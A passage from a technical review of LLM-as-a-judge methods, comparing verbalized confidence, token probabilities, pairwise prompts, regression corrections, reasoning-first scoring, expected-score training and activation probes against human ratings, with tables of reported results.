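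Thelwall and Yang also report that the stated percentages did not match the model's own scores. For articles with the common table, more than 90% of the scores were three stars, not the stated 40%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each score was the one given the highest percentage in a table, and the tables came from repeated runs of the same prompt. A judge that returned the common table every time would count as giving three stars 100% of the time, so it would fail this test even if its percentages were accurate.

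Newer models may be better at stating their confidence accurately. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked judges whether a text met a quality standard and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. The full prompt also warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both answers before deciding. On a set of fact-checking tasks, these additions reduced the calibration error of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right) from 8.9% to 3.8%. The full prompt made older models less accurate but not newer ones.

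Hsiao compared this confidence with G-Eval's expected score on SummEval, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The comparison covers only GPT models because, according to Hsiao, Claude has never returned log-probabilities and Gemini no longer does. The stated confidence agreed better with the experts in each new generation, while the expected score's agreement went up and down. On the two GPT-5 models, the stated confidence's agreement also dropped less than the expected score's on qualities that the experts disagreed about, such as relevance.

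These results do not show that stated confidence contains more information than token probabilities. The judge argued both sides before stating its confidence, whereas the G-Eval prompt asked only for a rating, so the extra reasoning may explain the difference. A judge can also lose less agreement on subjective qualities without agreeing more with people, since one that agreed equally poorly on every quality would lose none. Hsiao measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which favours scores with many ties, so it may favour stated confidence because models tend to give it in round numbers. A fair test would give both methods the same reasoning and compare their accuracy on pairs.

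GPT-5 shows a similar pattern in pairwise comparisons. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports a calibration error of 0.12 for the judge's stated probability that one answer was better and 0.27 for its token probabilities. Better calibration may not improve the ranking. If a judge gives every verdict a probability of 0.99 but is right 80% of the time, replacing each 0.99 with 0.80 removes the calibration error without changing any verdict.

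Evidence from tasks other than judging is mixed. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated distributions to predict survey answers, because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had found them more accurate than log-probabilities. For question answering, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier work in which stated distributions improved calibration on several datasets but worsened it for a small Qwen model on hard mathematics problems. A population's survey answers are facts about the world, so a model can predict them well without any insight into its own probabilities.

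Developers may still choose stated distributions because of their low cost. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a study of how models choose travel destinations, used them because both repeated sampling and reading logits were infeasible at its scale. Before relying on stated percentages, a developer can check a few hundred replies for repeated tables without human labels, which would have immediately revealed the problem with GPT-4o-mini.

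### Changing the question

A finer scale is the simplest change. Girrbach and colleagues had twelve judges score the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts on a 5-point scale and a 10-point scale. They counted how often the preferred answer scored higher, and how often it scored at least as high. The difference between the two figures is the tie rate, and their average is the accuracy with half a point for a tie. Averaged over the twelve judges, the results were:

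| Scale | Ties | Accuracy with half a point per tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 53% | 60.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 36% | 61.0% |

The finer scale removed a third of the ties but hardly improved accuracy, because it ordered the newly separated pairs correctly only slightly more often than incorrectly. Llama 70B improved more than most, from 71% to 75%. The labels were GPT-4's preferences, so the figures do not directly measure agreement with people.

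An even finer scale doesn't guarantee that the judge will make finer distinctions. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores in 66.5% of comparisons between similar answers.

A checklist replaces one broad question with several narrow ones, such as whether a summary names the main event and whether its dates are correct. The score is the number of "yes" answers. Ten questions allow eleven different scores, so a checklist can separate texts that fail on different numbers of points. It still loses how sure the judge was of each answer. Gulati and Wunder describe a written yes or no as a one-bit version of the underlying probability. If the judge is 95% sure that one summary's dates are correct and 55% sure about another's, both pass. A checklist's value also depends on whether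 its questions cover what people care about.

Pairwise prompts recover much more information than separate scoring. The same study compared GPT-5's separate scores with its direct choice between the two answers on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. In the table, recovery means how much of the possible improvement over random choice the judge achieves.

| Method | Ties | Accuracy with half a point per tie | Recovery |
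|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores from 0 to 100 | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise prompt | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the two answers tied when scored separately, although their reference scores differed. The pairwise prompt produced a verdict for 98% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. On MT-Bench, expected scores correctly ordered 62% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 71% of Llama-3.1-8B's. These results involve different judges and answers, and 500 of the 7,000 pairs were easy because they contained a deliberately bad answer. The reference scores came with the dataset and were not new human votes. Even so, the size of the improvement suggests that a pairwise prompt can replace most of what token probabilities add for choosing between two answers.

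The advantage of pairwise prompts is less certain with more than two answers. Comparing every pair takes more prompts, and the study found that pairwise prompts did not always help in stricter best-of-four tests with a limited budget. They also don't give developers a score they can compare across different prompts, as they can with expected scores.

### Correcting written scores with human labels

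A developer with some human ratings can train a small statistical model to predict them from the judge's output. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, tested several versions. The simplest uses the judge's written score $b$ and its written explanation $e$:

$$\hat{s} = \theta^\top \phi(e) + w\,b + c$$

Here $\phi(e)$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the explanation's content, and $\hat{s}$ is the predicted human rating. Linear regression on the human ratings fits $\theta$, $w$ and $c$. With $\theta = 0$, $w = 1$ and $c = 0$, the prediction equals the judge's own score, so the regression starts from that score and adjusts it.

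This version does not need token probabilities. Sahoo and colleagues used the embedding from the judge's final layer, which requires access to the weights, but they got similar results when they predicted ratings with another model's embeddings. A developer can therefore use the method with a text-only judge.

They trained it on about 860 human ratings of summaries on a 7-point scale and about 2,000 ratings of chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset on a 5-point scale. Each cell shows the judge's written score followed by the corrected score.

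| Judge and data | Mean squared error | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, summaries | 6.35 → 2.63 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 4.70 → 2.70 | 0.28 → 0.23 | 0.21 → 0.18 |
| Prometheus, HelpSteer2 | 2.23 → 1.43 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.15 → 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 2.19 → 1.37 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 0.19 → 0.24 |

The errors fell by 35 to 60%, but most of this came from correcting the overall level of the scores. If a prediction is well calibrated and has correlation $r$ with the human ratings, its squared error is $(1 - r^2)$ times their variance. From this formula and the table, we can estimate that always predicting the average human rating would give an error of about 2.9 for the summaries and 1.5 for HelpSteer2. The corrected scores had only slightly lower errors.

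The correction improved the ranking on HelpSteer2 but made it slightly worse on the summaries. It can break ties between texts with the same score because their explanations usually differ. Whether it breaks them correctly depends on how well the explanations reflect differences that people notice. Sahoo and colleagues did not compare the corrected scores with the expected score, so it is unclear which would rank texts better.

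Maia Polo and colleagues' method, Bridge, starts from the judge's probabilities rather than its written score. It assumes that each text has a hidden quality value $Z$ and that a human rater gives a higher score as $Z$ passes a series of cutoffs $\alpha_1 < \alpha_2 < \dots$. For scores other than the lowest and highest, the probability of score $k$ is

$$P(k) = \sigma(\alpha_{k+1} - Z) - \sigma(\alpha_k - Z)$$

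where $\sigma$ here is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Bridge first finds the value of $Z$ that best fits the judge's probabilities for each text. It then uses the human labels to rescale these values and choose new cutoffs. If a judge is too generous, for instance, the cutoffs move up and a text that would have received a 4 receives a 3.

Bridge was tested on human ratings from BiGGen Bench and on 5,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. It was fitted with 20 to 320 human labels. Averaged over six judges, Bridge improved accuracy, calibration and the fit between predicted and actual ratings. Logistic regression on the same probabilities also improved on the raw judge, and Bridge matched or beat the regression.

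Bridge can run on a text-only judge, but it needs repeated sampling to estimate the probabilities. In its basic form, it leaves the order of the texts unchanged because the rescaling moves every $Z$ in the same direction. It can correct a judge that scores too high, but two texts whose samples gave the same distribution remain tied.

An extended version adds features of the text, such as its length, which can change the ranking. Computing these features requires no access to the judge. All six judges penalised longer answers relative to human raters on both datasets, so correcting for length raises the predicted human rating of long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the basic correction. A developer who needs a better ranking from a text-only judge will usually gain more from pairwise prompts or extra samples, and can use the human labels to convert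 the resulting scores to the human scale.

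## What happens to the probabilities when the judge reasons first?

A judge that reasons first usually becomes more certain of its score, so its token probabilities add less information to the score it writes. Those probabilities also reflect only one line of reasoning, and another run might reason differently and reach another score. In the most direct comparison, small judges rating texts agreed better with people when they skipped the reasoning and the user took the expected score, while GPT-4o did about equally well either way. Small judges choosing between two texts did better with reasoning.

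### Why one chain gives a narrow distribution

After a chain-of-thought, the probabilities of the score token depend on the chain $c$ as well as the prompt $x$. The chain may contain a sentence such as "the summary gets the date wrong", and most of the probability moves to scores that fit that sentence. Another run might have missed the wrong date. Over all the chains the judge could write, the probability of a score $s$ is

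$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, c)$$

A user who reads the token probabilities after one chain sees $p(s \mid x, c)$ for that chain only. The variance of the full distribution splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x, c)\big]}_{\text{within chains}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x, c]\big)}_{\text{between chains}}$$

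Token probabilities show the spread within a chain. Only repeated runs show how far the expected score moves from one chain to the next. In this invented example, the judge notices the wrong date in 60% of runs:

| Chain | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the wrong date (60%) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 3.05 |
| Misses it (40%) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.90 |
| All chains together | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 3.79 |

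The full distribution has a variance of 0.89, but only 0.06 of that is within chains. After either kind of chain, the expected score is within 0.1 of the written score and far from 3.79.

The judge's score distribution, averaged over all the chains of reasoning it could write, may differ from the distribution it gives when prompted for a score immediately. The two prompts differ, and the model may score a text differently when it hasn't written about it first.

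### How much the distribution narrows

Wang and colleagues had their judges either answer immediately or write a short explanation first. The table shows the average standard deviation of the resulting distributions, with every scale converted to 0–1.

| Judge and task | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, none | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pointwise scoring | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
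| GPT-4o, pairwise scoring | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o, choosing a text | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise scoring | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise scoring | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a text | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

The distribution narrowed in all twelve comparisons. For Llama's pointwise scoring on RewardBench, the standard deviation fell from 0.81 to 0.48 points on a 1-to-9 scale. When GPT-4o reasoned before choosing between two RewardBench answers, its probabilities were almost always so close to 0 or 1 that they added practically nothing to the verdict.

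### Does reasoning make scores less accurate?

When Wang and colleagues used the expected score, judges that skipped the reasoning were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. These cases cover pointwise and pairwise scoring by four judges on MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench. The three small judges account for 24 of the 30. GPT-4o did better without reasoning in 6 of its 10 cases, which is close to an even split. For pointwise scoring on MT-Bench, the results were:

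| Judge | Written, reasoning | Written, none | Expected, reasoning | Expected, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 80.5% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.5% | 66.2% | 62.6% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 72.5% | 73.5% | 72.1% | 81.6% |

A developer who sees only written scores would conclude that reasoning helps Llama, and one who reads the probabilities would conclude the opposite.

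After the judge reasons, the expected score improves less on the written score, mainly because fewer pairs tie. Reasoning cut the share of tied pairs from 21% to 13% for GPT-4o and from 45% to 25% for Llama. On the pairs that still tied, the expected score picked the right answer 62% of the time for GPT-4o and 65% for Llama, so the narrow distribution still contained some information about which text was better.

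Wang and colleagues attribute small judges' loss of accuracy to the narrowing of the distribution, but their figures only partly support this. GPT-4o's distribution narrowed proportionally more than Llama's, yet its accuracy hardly changed. Mistral's written score also got worse with reasoning, and a written score doesn't use the distribution's spread. A simpler explanation for Mistral is that a small model's short explanations are often wrong, and the model then bases its score on the mistake.

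The harm from narrowing the probability distribution is clearer in squared error. On MT-Bench, reasoning raised the squared error of GPT-4o's expected score from 0.097 to 0.115, even though it slightly improved accuracy.

These results come from one prompt per task, and each judge wrote a single brief explanation with greedy decoding. They are weaker evidence about models trained to reason at length.

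### Choosing between two texts

Small judges need the reasoning when they have to name the better of two texts. With probabilities averaged over both orders, it raised accuracy on MT-Bench for every judge:

| Judge | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.5% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 33.4% | 75.4% |

The Prometheus result overstates the effect of reasoning first, because without reasoning the model's probabilities favoured the wrong answer. The gains for Llama and Mistral, 3.5 and 8 percentage points respectively, are better estimates.

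Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts in a single step is too hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of spread. Asking for a score for each text avoids the problem, because writing the scores is an intermediate step. With that format and no other reasoning, Prometheus and Llama both reached about 81%, better than either did when choosing a text after reasoning.

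Writing out a verdict for every pair first did not help GPT-4o rank all six MT-Bench answers to a question in one prompt. Its written ranking was right on 83.7% of pairs with these verdicts and 86.8% without them.

### Evaluation steps are not reasoning about the text

G-Eval is often described as a chain-of-thought method, and its results seem to contradict the finding that reasoning can hurt. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4's scores had an average Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.514 with the chain-of-thought and 0.500 without it. More than half of the improvement came from fluency, where the correlation rose from 0.403 to 0.455.

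However, this "chain-of-thought" is the list of evaluation steps in G-Eval's prompt, which GPT-4 wrote before it saw any summary. The judge writes nothing about the summary before scoring it, so no single line of reasoning narrows the distribution over scores. The gain is evidence that more detailed instructions help.

The order of score and explanation matters for the same reason, since an explanation that comes after the score cannot affect it. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter open-weight judge to rate generated text from 0 to 2. They adapted prompts that asked for an explanation and then a score, but found better agreement with human ratings when the score came first. This order also let them cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. They report the finding briefly in an appendix, without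 figures for the explanation-first version, and they were the human raters themselves. The finding suggests that reasoning first can lower agreement even when the probabilities aren't used.

### Quick and reasoned verdicts in newer judges

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens with verdicts that followed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Thirteen open-weight judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters could produce both kinds of verdict. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a student model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct.

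Quick verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones for 8 of the 13 judges in mathematics but less accurate for 8 of the 13 on general questions, where the largest differences occurred. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Across all tasks combined, quick verdicts were more accurate for all four judges with at least 8 billion parameters, while reasoned verdicts were more accurate for seven of the nine smaller ones.

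The advantage of quick verdicts in mathematics may be partly due to the prompt. Judges were told to look only at the final answer, and the labels came from code that checked only that answer. A judge that works through the solution may reject a correct answer because of a faulty step.

The study measured agreement with people only on SummEval. There, Phi-4 had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with the human ratings, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason before every answer, had 0.48. On 80 MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning did better, with 0.57 compared with 0.21 for Phi-4, but the reference scores came from two larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning may have done well because it judges like those models rather than like people.

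*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) provides stronger support for reasoning. It compares Qwen3 judges with their built-in reasoning switched on and off. On a multilingual version of RewardBench, average accuracy was 84.5% with reasoning and 75.6% without. In many RewardBench pairs, one answer is worse because it contains a definite error, so this advantage may not carry over to choices between two acceptable answers.

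The quality of the reasoning also matters. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge on thinking traces inferred by larger models. The judge's average Kendall correlation with human ratings rose from 0.197 to 0.281. This gain is over the original model, so it combines the effects of better reasoning and training on the task.

### Training a judge for its expected score

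A developer with weight access can train the judge so that its probabilities remain useful after it reasons. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the judge for putting probability on the correct score and ignores distance, so if the right score is 1, a 5 costs no more than a 2. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, add a penalty on the expected score:

$$\ell = \lambda \Big( \sum_s s\, p(s \mid x, c) - y \Big)^2 - \log p(c, y \mid x)$$

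Here $y$ is the correct score. The squared term pulls the expected score towards $y$, and the logarithmic term trains the judge to write the chain and the score. Training has two stages. The judge first learns from chains that GPT-4 wrote. It then writes its own chain for every training text, and Chiang and colleagues train a fresh copy of the model on these chains, paired with the original scores.

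The second stage is needed because the judge has to rely on its own chains in practice. After the first stage, its typical error on the training texts was 0.12 points with GPT-4's chains and 0.63 points with its own.

The table shows average Pearson correlations over four test sets, with Mistral-7B as the judge.

| Training objective | Chains used in training | Score used | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
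| Ordinary | None | Written | 0.488 |
| Ordinary | GPT-4's | Written | 0.557 |
| Ordinary | The judge's own | Written | 0.521 |
| Ordinary | The judge's own | Expected | 0.617 |
| With the penalty | None | Expected | 0.623 |
| With the penalty | GPT-4's | Expected | 0.556 |
| With the penalty | The judge's own | Expected | 0.650 |

When the judge was trained in the ordinary way on its own reasoning chains, using the expected score instead of the written score raised the correlation by 0.096, a large gain for a judge that has already reasoned. Part of that gain may come from removing randomness, because Chiang and colleagues appear to sample the written score. Once training includes the penalty, reasoning adds only 0.027 to the correlation, and it lowers the correlation if the judge learns from GPT-4's chains alone.

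Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains from the expected score in *REAL* for judges without this training. Using the expected score raised Prometheus's average Pearson correlation from 0.591 to 0.607 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.436 to 0.437. Kendall correlations fell for both judges, which can happen when a score has fewer ties.

REAL uses reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes several chains of reasoning for each text and learns from the better ones. Suppose the right score is 5 and two chains lead to a written 5, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.8. A reward based only on the written score would be the same for both. REAL's reward also depends on the expected score and the probability of the right answer, so it is higher for the first chain. REAL raised Mistral's correlation to 0.679, from 0.632 under TRACT. Reinforcement learning that rewarded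 only exact matches reached 0.641.

These correlations are weak evidence about agreement with people. GPT-4 produced all the training scores and the labels of one test set. The labels of the other test sets are averages of ratings from people or GPT-4.

### Averaging several chains

Averaging over several chains recovers the spread that one chain hides. A user with probability access can average the expected scores from $n$ chains, and a user with text-only access can average $n$ written scores. If $W$ is the variance within chains and $B$ the variance between them, the averages have variances of

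$$\frac{B}{n} \quad \text{with probabilities}, \qquad \frac{W + B}{n} \quad \text{without}$$

In the example of the wrong date, $W$ is 0.06 and $B$ is 0.82, so 20 chains with probabilities are about as precise as 22 without. A judge that scores without reasoning first has no chains to vary, so one reading of the probabilities replaces all the sampling. Text-only access is therefore a much smaller handicap when the judge reasons first, provided its chains lead to different scores.

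Chiang and colleagues found that averaging more chains improved Prometheus and a judge with ordinary training, but not TRACT. For REAL, Zhang and colleagues report average Pearson correlations of 0.679 with one chain and 0.681 with four or ten. If the variation between chains is random noise, this difference implies that noise makes up only about 1% of the variance in REAL's scores. Training on the expected score seems to have made the chains give similar scores, so one is enough. The chains may still share an error, which averaging cannot correct.

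Many judge models in 2026 always reason before answering. Laddha and colleagues could not get quick verdicts from such models because the reasoning used up the 10 tokens allowed. Most closed reasoning models also withhold token probabilities, so averaging the written scores from several samples is often the only way to see their uncertainty. Each sample needs a new reasoning chain. Ten chains of 1,000 tokens use 10,000 output tokens per text, whereas an expected score without reasoning needs only one.

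*Score × Decoder* (2026), which aims to reduce hallucinations, offers a possible compromise between reasoning first and answering immediately. It inserts a countdown or a row of dots into the prompt before the verdict, so the model can do more computation without writing out its reasoning. The verdict's probabilities then don't depend on one particular line of reasoning. Whether this would bring a judge closer to human ratings is an open question.

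None of these studies uses human votes to compare averaging over several reasoning chains with taking the same judge's expected score without reasoning. Wang and colleagues say they did not explore averaging many chains. GPT-6.1 Terra would suit such a test because it can reason before answering and returns token probabilities when reasoning is off.

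## Do a judge's activations hold more than its token probabilities?

Scores derived from a judge's activations can agree with people better than scores derived from its token probabilities, but the gain depends on the task and the labels available. For judges rating single answers, combining readings from all layers raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.01 to 0.13 over the expected score. Probes trained on labelled pairs gained up to 39 percentage points on a benchmark with a misleading surface cue, but at most 6 points on human votes between chatbot answers. All of these methods require access to the judge's weights.

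### Combining the score readings of every layer

The fixed matrix that turns a judge's last-layer activations into logits also works on earlier layers, whose lists of activations have the same length. A user can therefore see which scores the judge would favour if it stopped at any given layer. Researchers call this technique the logit lens. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use it in a method called LAGER, which has four steps:

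1. Give the judge a text and a scoring prompt, and record every layer's activations at the position where the score comes next.
2. Multiply each layer's activations by the matrix and keep only the logits of the score tokens.
3. Add up these logits across the layers, giving each layer a weight.
4. Apply the softmax to the sums and calculate the expected score.

$$\hat z(s) = \sum_{l=0}^{L} w_l\, z_l(s)$$

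Here $z_l(s)$ is the logit of score $s$ at layer $l$, and $w_l$ is that layer's weight. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer. If the last layer's weight is 1 and the other weights are 0, the result is the ordinary expected score.

The simplest version gives every layer the same weight and needs no labels. Lai and colleagues also tuned the weights once for each judge, using 1,000 human-rated samples from the HelpSteer dataset, and kept them fixed for all tests. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings when the judge scored without reasoning, averaged over FLASK, BiGGen Bench and a separate part of HelpSteer.

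| Judge | Written score | Expected score | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.224 | 0.240 | 0.364 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.327 | 0.401 | 0.489 | 0.491 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.395 | 0.479 | 0.416 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.509 | 0.503 | 0.541 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.497 | 0.535 | 0.544 | 0.548 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.571 | 0.572 |

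Tuned LAGER beat the expected score for all six judges. For four of them, equal weights did almost as well as tuned ones, so their gain required activations but no labels. InternLM3 improved only with tuned weights, and equal weights did worse than the expected score. When the judges reasoned first, tuned LAGER's average gain over the expected score fell from 0.07 to 0.03.

The gain was also much smaller on a different task, in which three of the judges rated the strength of characters' emotions in dialogues from 1 to 9. Replacing the written score with the expected score raised the Spearman correlation by 0.02 to 0.17, and tuned LAGER added less than 0.02 more.

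### Why earlier layers might help

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which each have 32 layers, expected scores computed from a single layer agreed best with human ratings at roughly layers 20 to 30 and less well at the last layer. Lai and colleagues suggest that the last layer specialises in predicting the next token and loses some fine distinctions in quality.

However, combining layers did not improve the judge's most probable score. On FLASK, the correlation for InternLM3's most probable score fell from 0.423 with the last layer alone to 0.373 with LAGER's combined logits. Mistral-7B's correlation barely changed. The benefit appears only in the expected score, so it comes from how LAGER spreads probability over the other scores.

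A higher temperature also changes that spread, and it needs no activations. Early layers may contribute little to the combined logits while taking weight away from the last layer, which would flatten the distribution. In this invented example, flattening reverses the order of two texts that both have a written score of 4:

| | Logit of 3 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Expected score, T = 1 | Expected score, T = 4 |
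|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text C | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4.07 | 4.06 |
| Text D | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4.04 | 4.15 |

At the higher temperature, the judge's strong rejection of a 3 for text D counts for more. A user with access to the probabilities could also raise the temperature, but the ablation in *Beyond the Surface* doesn't test this. Temperature doesn't change which score is most probable, so it can't explain why the most probable score at some middle layers also agreed better with people than the last layer's did. But with 33 sets of activations to compare, a few may agree better by chance. Comparing LAGER with the last layer's expected score at several temperatures would show how much of the gain depends on the activations.

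### Training a probe at the verdict

Unlike LAGER, which reuses the judge's own output matrix, a probe learns a new way of reading the activations. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes for pairwise comparison. Their prompt contains two texts and a question, such as which text is more coherent. They complete it once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2", and record the last layer's activations at the final token each time.

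They then subtract the average activations for each ending, which removes whatever always distinguishes a "1" from a "2". The probe uses the difference between the two results:

$$P(\text{text 1 is better}) = \sigma\big(w^\top(\tilde\phi_1 - \tilde\phi_2)\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi_1$ and $\tilde\phi_2$ are the activations after subtraction, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $w$ contains one weight per activation. The supervised version finds $w$ by logistic regression on labelled pairs. The unsupervised version uses no labels and sets $w$ to the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. This direction separates the pairs into two groups, but a user still needs a few labels or some other rule to tell which group favours text 1.

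Maiya and colleagues compared the probes with a fair baseline, the judge's token probabilities for "1" and "2" averaged over both orders of the texts. Both methods run the judge twice per pair. They tested 15 open-weight models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, mostly on three datasets of human-rated summaries and stories and three sets of common-sense questions. The unsupervised probe did better than the averaged probabilities for every model except the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Supervised probes, trained on 5,000 examples, did better still.

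The probes again did better than the token probabilities on MT-Bench, with an F1 score of about 0.8 against the majority human vote. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

The unsupervised result is good evidence that activations contain information about quality that is missing from the probabilities, because human preferences did not shape the probe's direction. Unsupervised probes transferred well between tasks. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, one fitted to stories had an F1 score of 0.76 on SummEval, the same as one fitted to news summaries from another dataset. The supervised probe fitted to stories reached only 0.63, presumably because it had learned details of how people rated the stories.

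### Probes without human labels

Girrbach and colleagues used supervised probes to rate single answers. They recorded the activations at the position where the judge would write its score, then trained the probes to separate good answers from bad ones. One training set used preferences annotated by GPT-4, and the other treated answers from strong models as good and answers from weak models as bad. They also tried human votes from Chatbot Arena as labels but found the signal too weak to be useful in practice.

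The table compares the probes with the written score and with the better of two probability-based scores, the expected score and the probability of "yes". For each judge, it shows results from the better of the two training sets.

| Judge | Pairs: written | Pairs: probability | Pairs: probe | Ratings: written | Ratings: probability | Ratings: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
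| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The accuracies are averages over ten sets of pairs, and the Pearson correlations are averages over seven sets of ratings. The columns for individual sets of pairs appear to be in a different order for the probes than for the other methods, which would not affect the averages.

For Phi-4 and Qwen3, the probe ordered pairs no better than a well-chosen token probability. It did help with Prometheus, whose probabilities were useless under these prompts. A developer whose judge doesn't follow a scoring prompt can still get a score from its activations, although Wang and colleagues fixed the same problem more simply by writing the start of Prometheus's reply.

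On single ratings, the probes did worse than written scores for Phi-4 and Qwen3. Girrbach and colleagues think training on good-or-bad labels pushed the probes' outputs towards the extremes. Such labels also contain no information about how good an answer is.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) describes a related method, Representation-as-a-Judge, which appeared at ICLR 2026. The method predicts scores for separate qualities of a text from the intermediate activations of small models. It aims to replace a large judge at lower cost, so its success depends on how well a small model's activations reproduce good scores, which is a different question from whether a judge's activations are more informative than its own probabilities.

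### Fifty judges on eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram, two of the researchers behind the Indian-language study of judges, ran the broadest test of probes. Fifty open-weight judges compared pairs of answers from eight benchmarks, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. They read each judge in four ways:

- The verdict for one order of the answers.
- The average of the last layer's readings over both orders, which needs only probability access.
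- A probe on layer read-outs. The logit lens turns each layer's activations into one number, and a logistic regression combines these numbers. For a judge with 40 layers, it learns 41 parameters.
- A probe on the full activations, compressed to 48 numbers.

The probes were trained on labeled pairs from the same benchmark they were tested on, but never on the test pairs. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same kind of labels but given only the answers' lengths.

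| Benchmark | Verdict | Both orders | Probe, layer read-outs | Probe, full activations | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 | 0.96 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 | 0.80 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.77 |
| MT-Bench | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 | 0.62 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 | 0.59 |
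| JudgeBench | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 | 0.51 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 | 0.49 |
| Mean | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.721 | 0.66 |

Averaging the two orders raised mean accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points without any labels. The probe on layer read-outs added another 7 points, and the one on full activations added nearly 10. The average gain over a single verdict was positive in all 21 model families, so it does not depend on a few unusual judges.

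Two benchmarks, LLMBar and RewardBench 2, account for about 80% of the probes' gain over the order-averaged verdict. Without those two and the easy part of RewardBench, the gain falls to less than 1 point for layer read-outs and about 2 points for full activations. None of the three benchmarks consists of human votes.

Agreement with people's preferences improved much less. On MT-Bench, the two probes beat the order-averaged verdict by 4 and 6 points. On Chatbot Arena they beat it by about 1 and 2 points, and on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, both did worse than the verdict.

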